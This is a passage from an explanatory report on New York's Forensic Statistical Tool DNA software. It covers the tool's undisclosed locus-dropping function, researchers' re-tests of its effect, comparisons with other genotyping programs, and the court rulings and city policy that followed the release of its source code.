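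The error probably arose from the way such programs handle alleles that do not appear in the mixture. They commonly treat those alleles as a single group and calculate its frequency by subtracting the observed alleles' frequencies from 1. Because laboratories assign very rare alleles a minimum frequency, the observed frequencies can add up to more than 1, which gives the group a negative frequency. OCME prevented this by leaving out any locus where the total came close to 1.

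Mitchell also argued that these loci were uninformative because virtually anyone could have contributed to them. Her premise is roughly right. If the observed alleles make up 97 percent of the alleles in a population, about 94 percent of people (0.97 × 0.97) carry only observed alleles. But these loci may still be informative about some suspects, because the number of contributors limits how the alleles can be divided among them.

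Take the six-allele example again and suppose that the mixture came from three people, with no drop-out or drop-in. Each person must have supplied two of the six alleles. If all three are unknown, there are 720 ways to order the six alleles among them. If one of the three is the suspect, there are only 24 ways to order the other four. For a suspect whose two alleles have frequencies p and q, the ratio at that locus is

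LR = 24 / (720 × p × q) = 1 / (30pq)

A suspect with the two most common alleles (frequencies 0.30 and 0.25) gets a likelihood ratio of about 0.44, while a suspect with the two rarest (0.07 and 0.04) gets about 12. FST's allowances for drop-out and drop-in would change these figures, but a locus that almost anyone could have contributed to can still matter a good deal to a particular defendant.

Mitchell testified that other experts endorsed leaving out such loci, and that a performance check had shown the program still worked properly. An outside audit also found the change acceptable. But *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that OCME compared the old and new versions on only twelve samples in 2011, and that only two lost a locus, one each. OCME added four samples in 2013, and none of those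 lost any. Two dropped loci are far too few to show how often the function would drop loci in casework or how it would change the likelihood ratios for innocent people.

Summarizing Mitchell's testimony, the Second Circuit wrote that alleles adding up to 97 percent or more "had not occurred during validation." As the court recorded it, that statement is wrong, because Matthews and colleagues later found that the function dropped at least one locus from 104 of the 439 validation mixtures (23.7 percent). Mitchell may have meant that no *negative ratio* had occurred during validation, which would be consistent with their finding.

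The testimony also showed that OCME had admitted to the change that Adams found. When OCME employees conceded in state court that a code change had affected FST's calculations, Torres thought it was "possibly a different code change," but he was writing while the protective order still prevented Adams from describing his findings. In *Jones*, after the order was lifted, Adams testified mainly about the same 97 percent rule that Mitchell had defended. He said that the rule made FST unreliable because it changed the ratios, and that OCME needed to test its effect more extensively.

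Lien's claim that the methodology had not changed is difficult to accept. OCME had told the state's reviewers that FST multiplied the ratios for 15 loci, but after June 2011 the program often multiplied fewer. Even if the numerical effect was usually small, the subcommittee did not know about the rule and so could not assess it.

### Testing the function on OCME's mixtures

Matthews and colleagues measured the effect by running two copies of the code that ProPublica had released, one with the function on and one with it off. The copy with the function off stood in for the original version of FST, whose code OCME had not released. The team included Adams and Dan Krane, both defense experts, and two defense lawyers, one of them Hughes. They used OCME's validation data, which the defense had received on paper and then scanned and partly transcribed.

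They first compared the 439 mixtures with their real contributors, in 1,245 comparisons. The function changed the verbal label in 36 of these, or 2.9 percent, making it less favorable to the prosecution in 24 and more favorable in 12. The ratio fell from above 1 to below 1 in three comparisons and rose from below 1 to above 1 in one. These changes were small next to the number of real contributors FST already missed. It gave a ratio below 1 in 255 comparisons with the function off and 257 with it on, about a fifth in each case.

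To test the function's effect on non-contributors, the team selected 40 mixtures that had lost loci and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed to it, making 28,000 comparisons. They concluded that the function "skewed results toward false inclusion," meaning that it tended to push non-contributors toward a ratio above 1. Their table of verbal labels doesn't support this as a general claim, because it contains 23 false inclusions with the function off and 23 with it on.

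| Support for the false inclusion | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| Limited (1 to 10) | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate (10 to 100) | 4 | 7 |
| Strong (100 to 1,000) | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong (over 1,000) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 23 |

The labels of non-contributors also moved toward exclusion more often than toward inclusion, by 73 to 43. Those figures add up to 116 changes, although the paper's text gives 115. According to the text, five people went from a correct exclusion to a false inclusion and four went the other way. In the table, four went from exclusion to inclusion, one from a ratio of exactly 1 to inclusion, and five from inclusion to exclusion. Only the table's figures fit its totals.

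The table gives some support to this concern. False inclusions with a ratio of at least 10 rose from five to nine when the function was on, so a few innocent people would have faced stronger evidence even though the total number of false inclusions did not change. Nine results among 28,000 are too few to establish a trend, especially since they all come from the same 40 mixtures.

The skew appears in a graph that plots each non-contributor's ratio with the function on against the ratio with it off. The graph includes all four population ratios, but OCME reported only the lowest. It also counts changes that would have made no difference in court. If the function raised a ratio from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, the point on the graph would move toward inclusion, but both results would strongly favor the defendant. In 27,705 of the 28,000 comparisons, the tool gave the strongest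 exclusion label both with and without the function.

Mitchell had described a similar pattern in *Jones*, testifying that the change generally made the ratio "less strong in either direction." That means a lower ratio for many real contributors and a higher one for many non-contributors, which is what Matthews and colleagues saw in their graphs. Mitchell presented this as caution, while they presented it as a loss of accuracy. The change is cautious when the suspect left the DNA, but an innocent suspect may lose helpful evidence.

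Matthews and colleagues also noted that their false-inclusion rate, 0.08 percent, was higher than the 0.03 percent in OCME's validation study. The rate was also 0.08 percent with the function turned off, so the function did not cause the difference. OCME's figure covered all 439 mixtures, while the 40 in this test all had enough different alleles to trigger the function. Of those 40, 28 were three-person mixtures and 23 had gone through high-sensitivity testing. The two studies also used different sets of non-contributors.

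Overall, the function changed the label in 0.4 percent of the non-contributor comparisons, but those comparisons include thousands of people whom an analyst would have excluded by eye before running FST. In 294 comparisons, at least one version gave a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000, and the label changed in 39 percent of those. The missing loci therefore mattered more for a defendant with a result in that range than for non-contributors overall. The 39 percent applies only to mixtures that lost a locus, and most of the validation mixtures did not lose one.

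Clarkson University's *Our Work* lists the data files the team made public. The files include FST's results for real contributors with and without the function, but results for non-contributors only with it on. Anyone who wants to check the most disputed comparison case by case would have to run FST again with the function off.

### Which suspects the function helped

Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2019), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, built a near copy of FST's model and applied it to simulated mixtures of three people's DNA. They looked at loci where five or six alleles appeared. On average, dropping a locus with six alleles lowered the ratio, which favored the suspect, while dropping one with five raised it. The rule also usually favored suspects with rare alleles and often worked against those with common ones.

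The formula for the six-allele example helps explain why the effect of removing a locus depends on how common the suspect's alleles are. If a suspect's rare alleles appear in the mixture, the ratio at that locus is high, and removing the locus takes away evidence for the prosecution. Removal can instead take away evidence for the defense if the alleles are common, because the ratio may then be below 1.

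Gasston and colleagues did not simulate two-person mixtures, which made up 12 of the 40 mixtures in the non-contributor test by Matthews and colleagues. The averages from their simulations also can't show whether the function helped or harmed a particular defendant.

Two of the authors, John Buckleton and Jo-Anne Bright, were developers of STRmix. In their 2022 paper with other STRmix developers, they concluded from both studies that the function did not systematically assist the prosecution, but they called its tendency to raise ratios for non-contributors "undesirable," though apparently small. Their commercial tie gives them no obvious reason to defend a program that STRmix had replaced. But they had an interest in a related dispute, because defense lawyers were citing FST's hidden function when requesting the code of other programs, including STRmix.

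That dispute was about how people find errors in forensic software. Buckleton and colleagues described 18 errors in DNA programs, including the Pen B discrepancy, and said that testing or use had first exposed all of them. They concluded that reading code is unlikely to find errors unless someone also tests the program. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), in a declaration for a defendant seeking access to TrueAllele's code, wrote that such flaws "frequently went undiscovered until the source code was reviewed." FST's history supports part of each side's argument. Adams noticed the problem by running the program and explained it by reading the code. Hughes's team could neither run the program nor read the code, and never learned why its results differed. Buckleton and colleagues accept that a reviewer could have found this function by reading the code alone, and they support a defendant's right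 to see source code under supervision and a nondisclosure agreement.

Some of these researchers later testified for opposing sides in the *Burrus* hearing. According to Chun, Buckleton's co-author James Curran also testified for the prosecution, while the defense called Adams, Krane and Jeanna Matthews.

### Comparisons with other programs

Releasing the code also let researchers compare FST with other programs on the same samples. In *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020) ran OCME's validation mixtures through FST and two open-source programs used in Europe, LRmix and EuroForMix. They collected about 1,200 results for real contributors and 336,000 for non-contributors from each setup. All three programs gave real contributors an average ratio above 1 and non-contributors an average below 1. For non-contributors, LRmix tended to give lower ratios than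 FST, and EuroForMix higher ones.

Much of the disagreement came from the settings. When the team matched the settings of LRmix and EuroForMix to FST's as closely as it could, including the drop-out and drop-in rates, a statistical measure of the differences among the programs fell from more than 8,000 to less than 100. The remaining differences were statistically significant, but even trivial differences can be significant with hundreds of thousands of results. The averages left out samples for which a program returned an error or no result, which happened most often with FST.

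In a separate test of LRmix, the team found that higher drop-out rates raised the ratios on average. Mitchell had claimed that FST's deliberately low drop-out rates reduced false positives, which Eli Shapiro disputed. The LRmix result gives Mitchell's claim some support, but it comes from a different program and can't rule out the opposite effect in an individual case.

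## What courts and officials did afterwards

### The two tests and the first rulings

Judges had disagreed about OCME's methods for years before ProPublica published the code, partly because state and federal courts in New York test scientific evidence differently. State judges apply the Frye test, named after a 1923 federal decision, by asking whether scientists in the relevant field generally accept a method as reliable. The side offering the evidence must show a consensus, though not unanimity, and the judge is not supposed to decide which scientists are right.

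Federal judges assess a method's reliability themselves under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They consider whether it can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Because acceptance is only one factor, a federal judge can admit a method that scientists still dispute.

The first state judges to hold Frye hearings on the methods admitted high-sensitivity testing in 2010 (*People v Megnath*, in Queens) and FST in 2013 (*People v Rodriguez*, in Manhattan). Mark Dwyer, a trial judge in Brooklyn, later excluded both after Legal Aid Society lawyers challenged the DNA evidence against two defendants. Jaquan Collins was accused of a shooting, and FST gave ratios of 972,000 and 19.4 for two swabs from the handlebars of the gunman's bicycle. Andrew Peaks was accused of a sexual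 assault, and the ratio for a sample from the victim's bra was 19.6.

Dwyer announced his ruling in 2014 and explained it in *People v Collins* (2015). He described his job as "counting scientists' votes" and found no consensus for either method. He accepted the mathematics of likelihood ratios, which the defense had not disputed. The disagreement was over how OCME estimated drop-out and drop-in, and whether its rules for interpreting small samples made up for the extra errors. Both defendants later pleaded guilty.

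A federal judge had meanwhile admitted high-sensitivity results against Johnny Morgan, whose 14.15-picogram sample had troubled Barry Scheck on the state commission. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld that decision in *United States v. Morgan* (2017). The appeals judges wrote that high-sensitivity testing had "significantly weaker evidence of reliability" than ordinary DNA analysis. But they could overturn the trial judge only if his ruling was "manifestly erroneous," and they decided it was not. They expressed no opinion about other cases, and their order set no precedent.

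### Dwyer's second ruling and *U.S. v. Jones*

On 16 October 2017, the week Judge Caproni unsealed the code, Dwyer excluded FST evidence again. ProPublica reported that the ruling covered two cases, but Dwyer's written opinion, *People v. Thompson*, names three defendants, all charged with illegal gun possession. He found that scientists had reached no consensus on FST since 2015.

The unsealing does not appear to have influenced him. When he published the opinion in 2019, he still called FST a "black box" that outsiders could not examine, explaining that he was describing the cases as they stood in October 2017. He acknowledged that by then most New York trial judges who had considered FST disagreed with him, and that *Collins* was "essentially a dead letter."

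*Thompson* also contains rare information about OCME's re-analysis of old samples. In Johnnie Jackson's case, the analyst had counted three contributors, and FST gave a ratio of 52.4 million. When OCME re-analyzed the mixture with STRmix, it found four contributors, too many for either program to calculate a ratio, according to Dwyer. In David Seepersad's case, the count rose from two to three, and the ratio, originally 172 million, rose by many orders of magnitude. The new result was worse for Seepersad, so a wrong count did not necessarily mean FST had overstated the evidence. Two cases can't show how often OCME miscounted, but they show that it happened in casework as well as in laboratory tests.

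The main challenge to FST in federal court failed. Dean Jones was accused of robbing a Bronx restaurant in December 2012 and shooting a customer in the leg. A glove found near the robber's discarded hat had DNA from at least three people, and FST gave a ratio of 1,340 for Jones. Judge Vernon Broderick held a five-day Daubert hearing and admitted the result. He found that only FST's error rate and general acceptance were seriously in dispute, and decided both points for the government.

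The Second Circuit affirmed the ruling on 13 July 2020. Jones had argued that FST's error rate was really 30 percent, the error in OCME's measurements of DNA quantity. The judges replied that the false-positive rate in OCME's validation study already reflected that error. They cited a rate of 0.0009 percent for ratios above 1,000, which means that about one in 100,000 comparisons with non-contributors gave a ratio that high. This is different from the share of ratios above 1,000 that pointed to the wrong person.

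The judges also said that any error would have been harmless, because DNA on the robber's hat matched Jones and his cellphone had moved with the robbers. To show general acceptance, they cited the "scores" of New York cases in which judges had admitted FST. Less than four months earlier, New York's highest court had rejected the reasoning in the leading decisions among those cases.

### *Williams* and the reversed convictions

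The Court of Appeals ruled on both high-sensitivity testing and FST in *People v Williams* (2020). Cadman Williams had shot a man dead in the Bronx in 2008. OCME used the two methods to link him to the gun, with a likelihood ratio of 125 million for DNA on the handle. The trial judge had refused to hold a Frye hearing, relying largely on *Megnath* and on the DNA Subcommittee's approval of FST. All seven appeals judges agreed that refusing the hearing was an error.

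Judge Eugene Fahey, writing for four of the judges, said that repeating a questionable decision in other courtrooms did not make it stronger. His main objection to FST was that "the sole developer and the sole user are the same," which he called "an invitation to bias." He accepted the subcommittee's approval as some evidence, but considered it an "insular endorsement" that could not replace review by scientists with no professional interest in the program.

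Chief Judge Janet DiFiore agreed that Williams should have had a hearing, but objected to the majority's "pejorative view" of OCME's work. In an opinion joined by two other judges, she argued that OCME had tested its methods extensively, and that the state commission and its subcommittee were the outside check the majority thought was missing. Her narrower concern was that one of the samples from the gun contained 17.2 picograms of DNA, and OCME appeared to have validated its interpretation of mixtures only down to 25 picograms. DiFiore was right that the laboratory had outside oversight, though the subcommittee had approved FST without seeing its code.

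The conviction stood because the other evidence was overwhelming, including video, an eyewitness and Williams's admission that he fired the gun. The court reached the same result that day in *People v Foster-Bey* (2020). Two police officers had testified that Elijah Foster-Bey shot one of them, and he had admitted firing but said it was an accident. The court did not decide in either case whether high-sensitivity testing or FST could pass the Frye test.

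ProPublica's work did not lead to these rulings either. The defense in *Foster-Bey* had asked for a hearing by 2013, and the trial judge in *Williams* had made his final decision on the defense's request for one in May 2015. Under New York law, the Court of Appeals had to judge such rulings by what scientists knew at the time of the decision, so research on the released code was not relevant.

*Williams* soon helped defendants whose cases depended more heavily on FST. In June 2020 the Appellate Division, Second Department, reversed the conviction in *People v Pelt*, a weapon case. Apart from the FST result, only circumstantial testimony from one witness linked the defendant to the weapon, as Freeman explained in *Frye Hearing Should Have Been Held* (2020). The same court reversed convictions for murder, assault and weapon possession in *People v Adeyeye* (2021), citing *Pelt* and another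 case, *People v Applewhite*. Mayer Herskovic's prosecution had ended when he won his appeal in 2018, but Pelt and Adeyeye won only new trials, and the decisions did not establish that the DNA results in their cases were wrong.

### *People v. Burrus*

In the case of James Burrus, accused of killing Lorraine Snell in Brooklyn in 1980, Judge Danny Chun held the Frye hearing that *Williams* required. The DNA came from under one of Snell's fingernails, and OCME had copied only 19 picograms of it. Between February and November 2022, O'Connor, Buckleton, Curran and a lawyer for the state commission testified for the prosecution, and Adams, Matthews, Krane and Angela van Daal testified for the defense.

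On 8 September 2023 Chun ruled that both methods passed the test. For high-sensitivity testing, he cited articles by Buckleton and the British forensic scientist Peter Gill defending OCME, as well as guidelines on similar methods from an FBI-sponsored working group, which had not endorsed them. He also noted that laboratories used such testing to identify missing people and re-examine convictions, and wrote that it made "no sense" for scientists to accept the technique for those purposes but not in criminal trials. He mentioned but did not answer Bruce Budowle's argument that missing-person cases differ because they often do not involve mixtures.

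An email from Mitchell Holland, whom Chun counted among the method's supporters, also weakens the ruling. Holland had testified for the prosecution in *Megnath*. In 2016 OCME's chief of laboratories, Timothy Kupferschmid, asked him to confirm that scientists generally accepted low copy number testing. Holland praised OCME's caution but wrote that it was fair to say "there isn't 'general acceptance'" of the approach, "depending on how you frame things."

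Chun relied on experts from outside OCME to address Fahey's objection to FST. Buckleton and Curran supported the program, although Curran had written LoComatioN, an earlier British program on which OCME modeled parts of FST. Chun decided that a jury should weigh the criticisms of OCME's drop-out rates and of the locus-dropping function. He also rejected Matthews and Adams's argument that FST should have met an engineering standard requiring independent checks of software whose failure could have catastrophic consequences. No forensic regulator required that standard, and neither STRmix nor TrueAllele met it.

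The consensus that Chun described is hard to find in his own list of experts. He named four forensic scientists who supported FST and six who opposed it, not counting Matthews and Adams. Lawyers chose these witnesses, so the numbers don't measure opinion across the field. Chun wrote that he was "more convinced" by the prosecution's experts, which suggests that he was judging their arguments, whereas Dwyer had tried to count how many experts were on each side. Dwyer also thought it senseless to ask jurors to weigh evidence whose value experts could not agree on, while Chun said that weighing disputed evidence had always been the jury's job.

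Other courts were divided too. In 2022 a New Jersey appeals court rejected both methods under the Frye test in *State v. Rochat*, partly because only OCME had used and examined FST. Chun declined to follow that decision, saying it demanded more proof than New York law did. Also in 2022, in *United States v. Wilbern*, the Second Circuit found no error in a federal judge's conclusion that scientists generally accepted OCME's high-sensitivity testing.

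The release of the code allowed witnesses at the *Burrus* hearing to discuss it, which the protective order would have prevented before October 2017. Matthews presented her team's test of the locus-dropping function, and Buckleton and Curran testified from their own reading of the code that OCME had not tried to hide the function. O'Connor gave a fuller account of the function's origin. He said that OCME found a negative ratio the day after FST went into use. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words of code, which gave some samples the wrong drop-out rates. According to O'Connor, OCME restored the code and added the function as a safeguard.

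Chun's decision allowed jurors to hear the evidence, but other trial judges do not have to follow it. It is unclear whether a jury convicted Burrus or whether an appeals court has reviewed the ruling. O'Connor testified that OCME still kept FST available for samples it had copied with its old chemical kit, so the dispute still had some relevance to current practice.

### The complaint to the inspector general

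The defense lawyers who wrote to the state inspector general in September 2017 never got the investigation they wanted. According to Chun, the inspector general's office referred the complaint to the Commission on Forensic Science, which referred it to the DNA Subcommittee. OCME sent the subcommittee a letter and its test data, including checks of the locus-dropping function. On 4 December the subcommittee wrote that it had found no significant malfunction and concluded that the complaint about FST had no merit.

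The panel that had approved both methods also reviewed the complaint about them. Most of its members had joined since it approved FST in 2010, so most were not reviewing their own votes. Still, its letter did not answer the main criticism of high-sensitivity testing. According to Chun's summary, the letter said the method could be used "in potentially identifying a major contributor" to a mixture, but the dispute was mostly about minor contributors and mixtures that analysts could not separate into profiles.

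The public knew little of this at the time. On 14 December two New York City Council committees questioned OCME about its forensic methods. Corey Johnson, who chaired the health committee, cited the 30 percent measurement error and FST's inability to allow for relatives, both from ProPublica's September article. He asked whether OCME would review old cases involving very small mixtures or was confident in all its past work. Barbara Sampson, the chief medical examiner, answered, "We are totally confident."

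ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*, published after the hearing, said the inspector general had not yet indicated whether she would investigate. The state commission had discussed the criticisms only in closed sessions, which its members could not talk about. The subcommittee had already written its letter.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record that OCME or anyone else systematically reviewed or retested the old cases. The new STRmix results in *Thompson* came from individual prosecutions. Johnson's questions are a documented result of ProPublica's reporting, but the lawyers sent their complaint to the inspector general before the article appeared. They based part of the complaint on Eugene Lien's affidavit from the litigation before Dwyer.

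### The city's algorithm law

New York City also considered making its agencies publish their code. Council Member James Vacca introduced a bill, Int. 1696, in August 2017, a month before the article on FST. It covered programs that agencies used to target services, impose penalties or police people. According to NYU Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill*, the bill's two main requirements were that agencies publish the source code and let members of the public submit data and see the program's results. If the bill had covered FST, it would have given defense lawyers the code and a way to run it.

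The mayor's office objected at an October hearing that publishing code could threaten New Yorkers' privacy and the city's cybersecurity. The city also argued that code was only a small part of how agencies made decisions, according to Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017). Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies, called the bill "unworkable" because it might expose confidential business information.

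The council unanimously passed a much weaker version in December, which created a task force instead of requiring agencies to publish code. The task force would study how agencies used algorithms, whether any of the systems discriminated, and how to explain them to the public. Mayor Bill de Blasio signed the bill on 11 January 2018, according to Fordham IPLJ's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018). InfoQ (2018) reported that the task force's final report was due in December 2019.

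ProPublica influenced this law through a different investigation. Vacca said he was inspired by its reporting on racial bias in software that predicted whether defendants would commit more crimes. The FST story added to the attention the subject received that autumn, but it appeared after Vacca had introduced the bill and so could not have prompted it.

### Access to other programs' code

FST became an example for defendants seeking the code of TrueAllele, the commercial program at issue in *People v. Chubbs*. In early 2021, a New Jersey appeals court and a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered prosecutors to give defense experts access to the code under nondisclosure agreements. At first the experts could read it only on an iPad and take notes by hand, but the defense later won the right to an electronic copy they could run. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal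 Cases Faces New Scrutiny* presented FST as a precedent and said that access to its code had revealed a flaw that tended to overestimate guilt. Later tests of the locus-dropping function do not support such a broad description.

New York's Court of Appeals took the opposite view in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield, convicted of strangling a man with an amplifier cord, argued that scientists could not accept TrueAllele when they had never seen its code. Ranajit Chakraborty supported him in an affidavit, although he had served on the DNA Subcommittee when it approved the program in 2011. DiFiore, now writing for the majority, held that validation studies were enough to show general acceptance. She also rejected Wakefield's claim that the code was a witness he had a constitutional right to confront, because he could cross-examine TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin.

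The result differed from *Williams* partly because other laboratories used TrueAllele and had carried out some of the studies. The majority also relied on the fact that prosecutors did not possess the code, which belonged to a private company, whereas FST's code had belonged to the city. Judge Jenny Rivera, who had joined the majority in *Williams*, disagreed. She thought the trial judge could not find general acceptance without independent experts examining the code, but agreed that the other evidence against Wakefield was overwhelming.

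On 26 March 2026, in *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware refused the defense access to TrueAllele's source code. The program had given a ratio of 11.5 trillion for Hunter Anderson's DNA on a gun. His lawyers had a description of the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to run the program with about 27,000 other DNA profiles. The judges considered this enough to test TrueAllele and wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device." Defense teams in FST cases had far less information before the Johnson case. Adams testified in *Burrus* that even after reading FST's code, he had found no log of its changes.

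One of Anderson's experts had seen TrueAllele's code in the earlier Pennsylvania case, which ended in a guilty plea. The judges held it against Anderson that this expert named no specific flaw in the program and that the defense had not asked for relief from the Pennsylvania protective order to present one.
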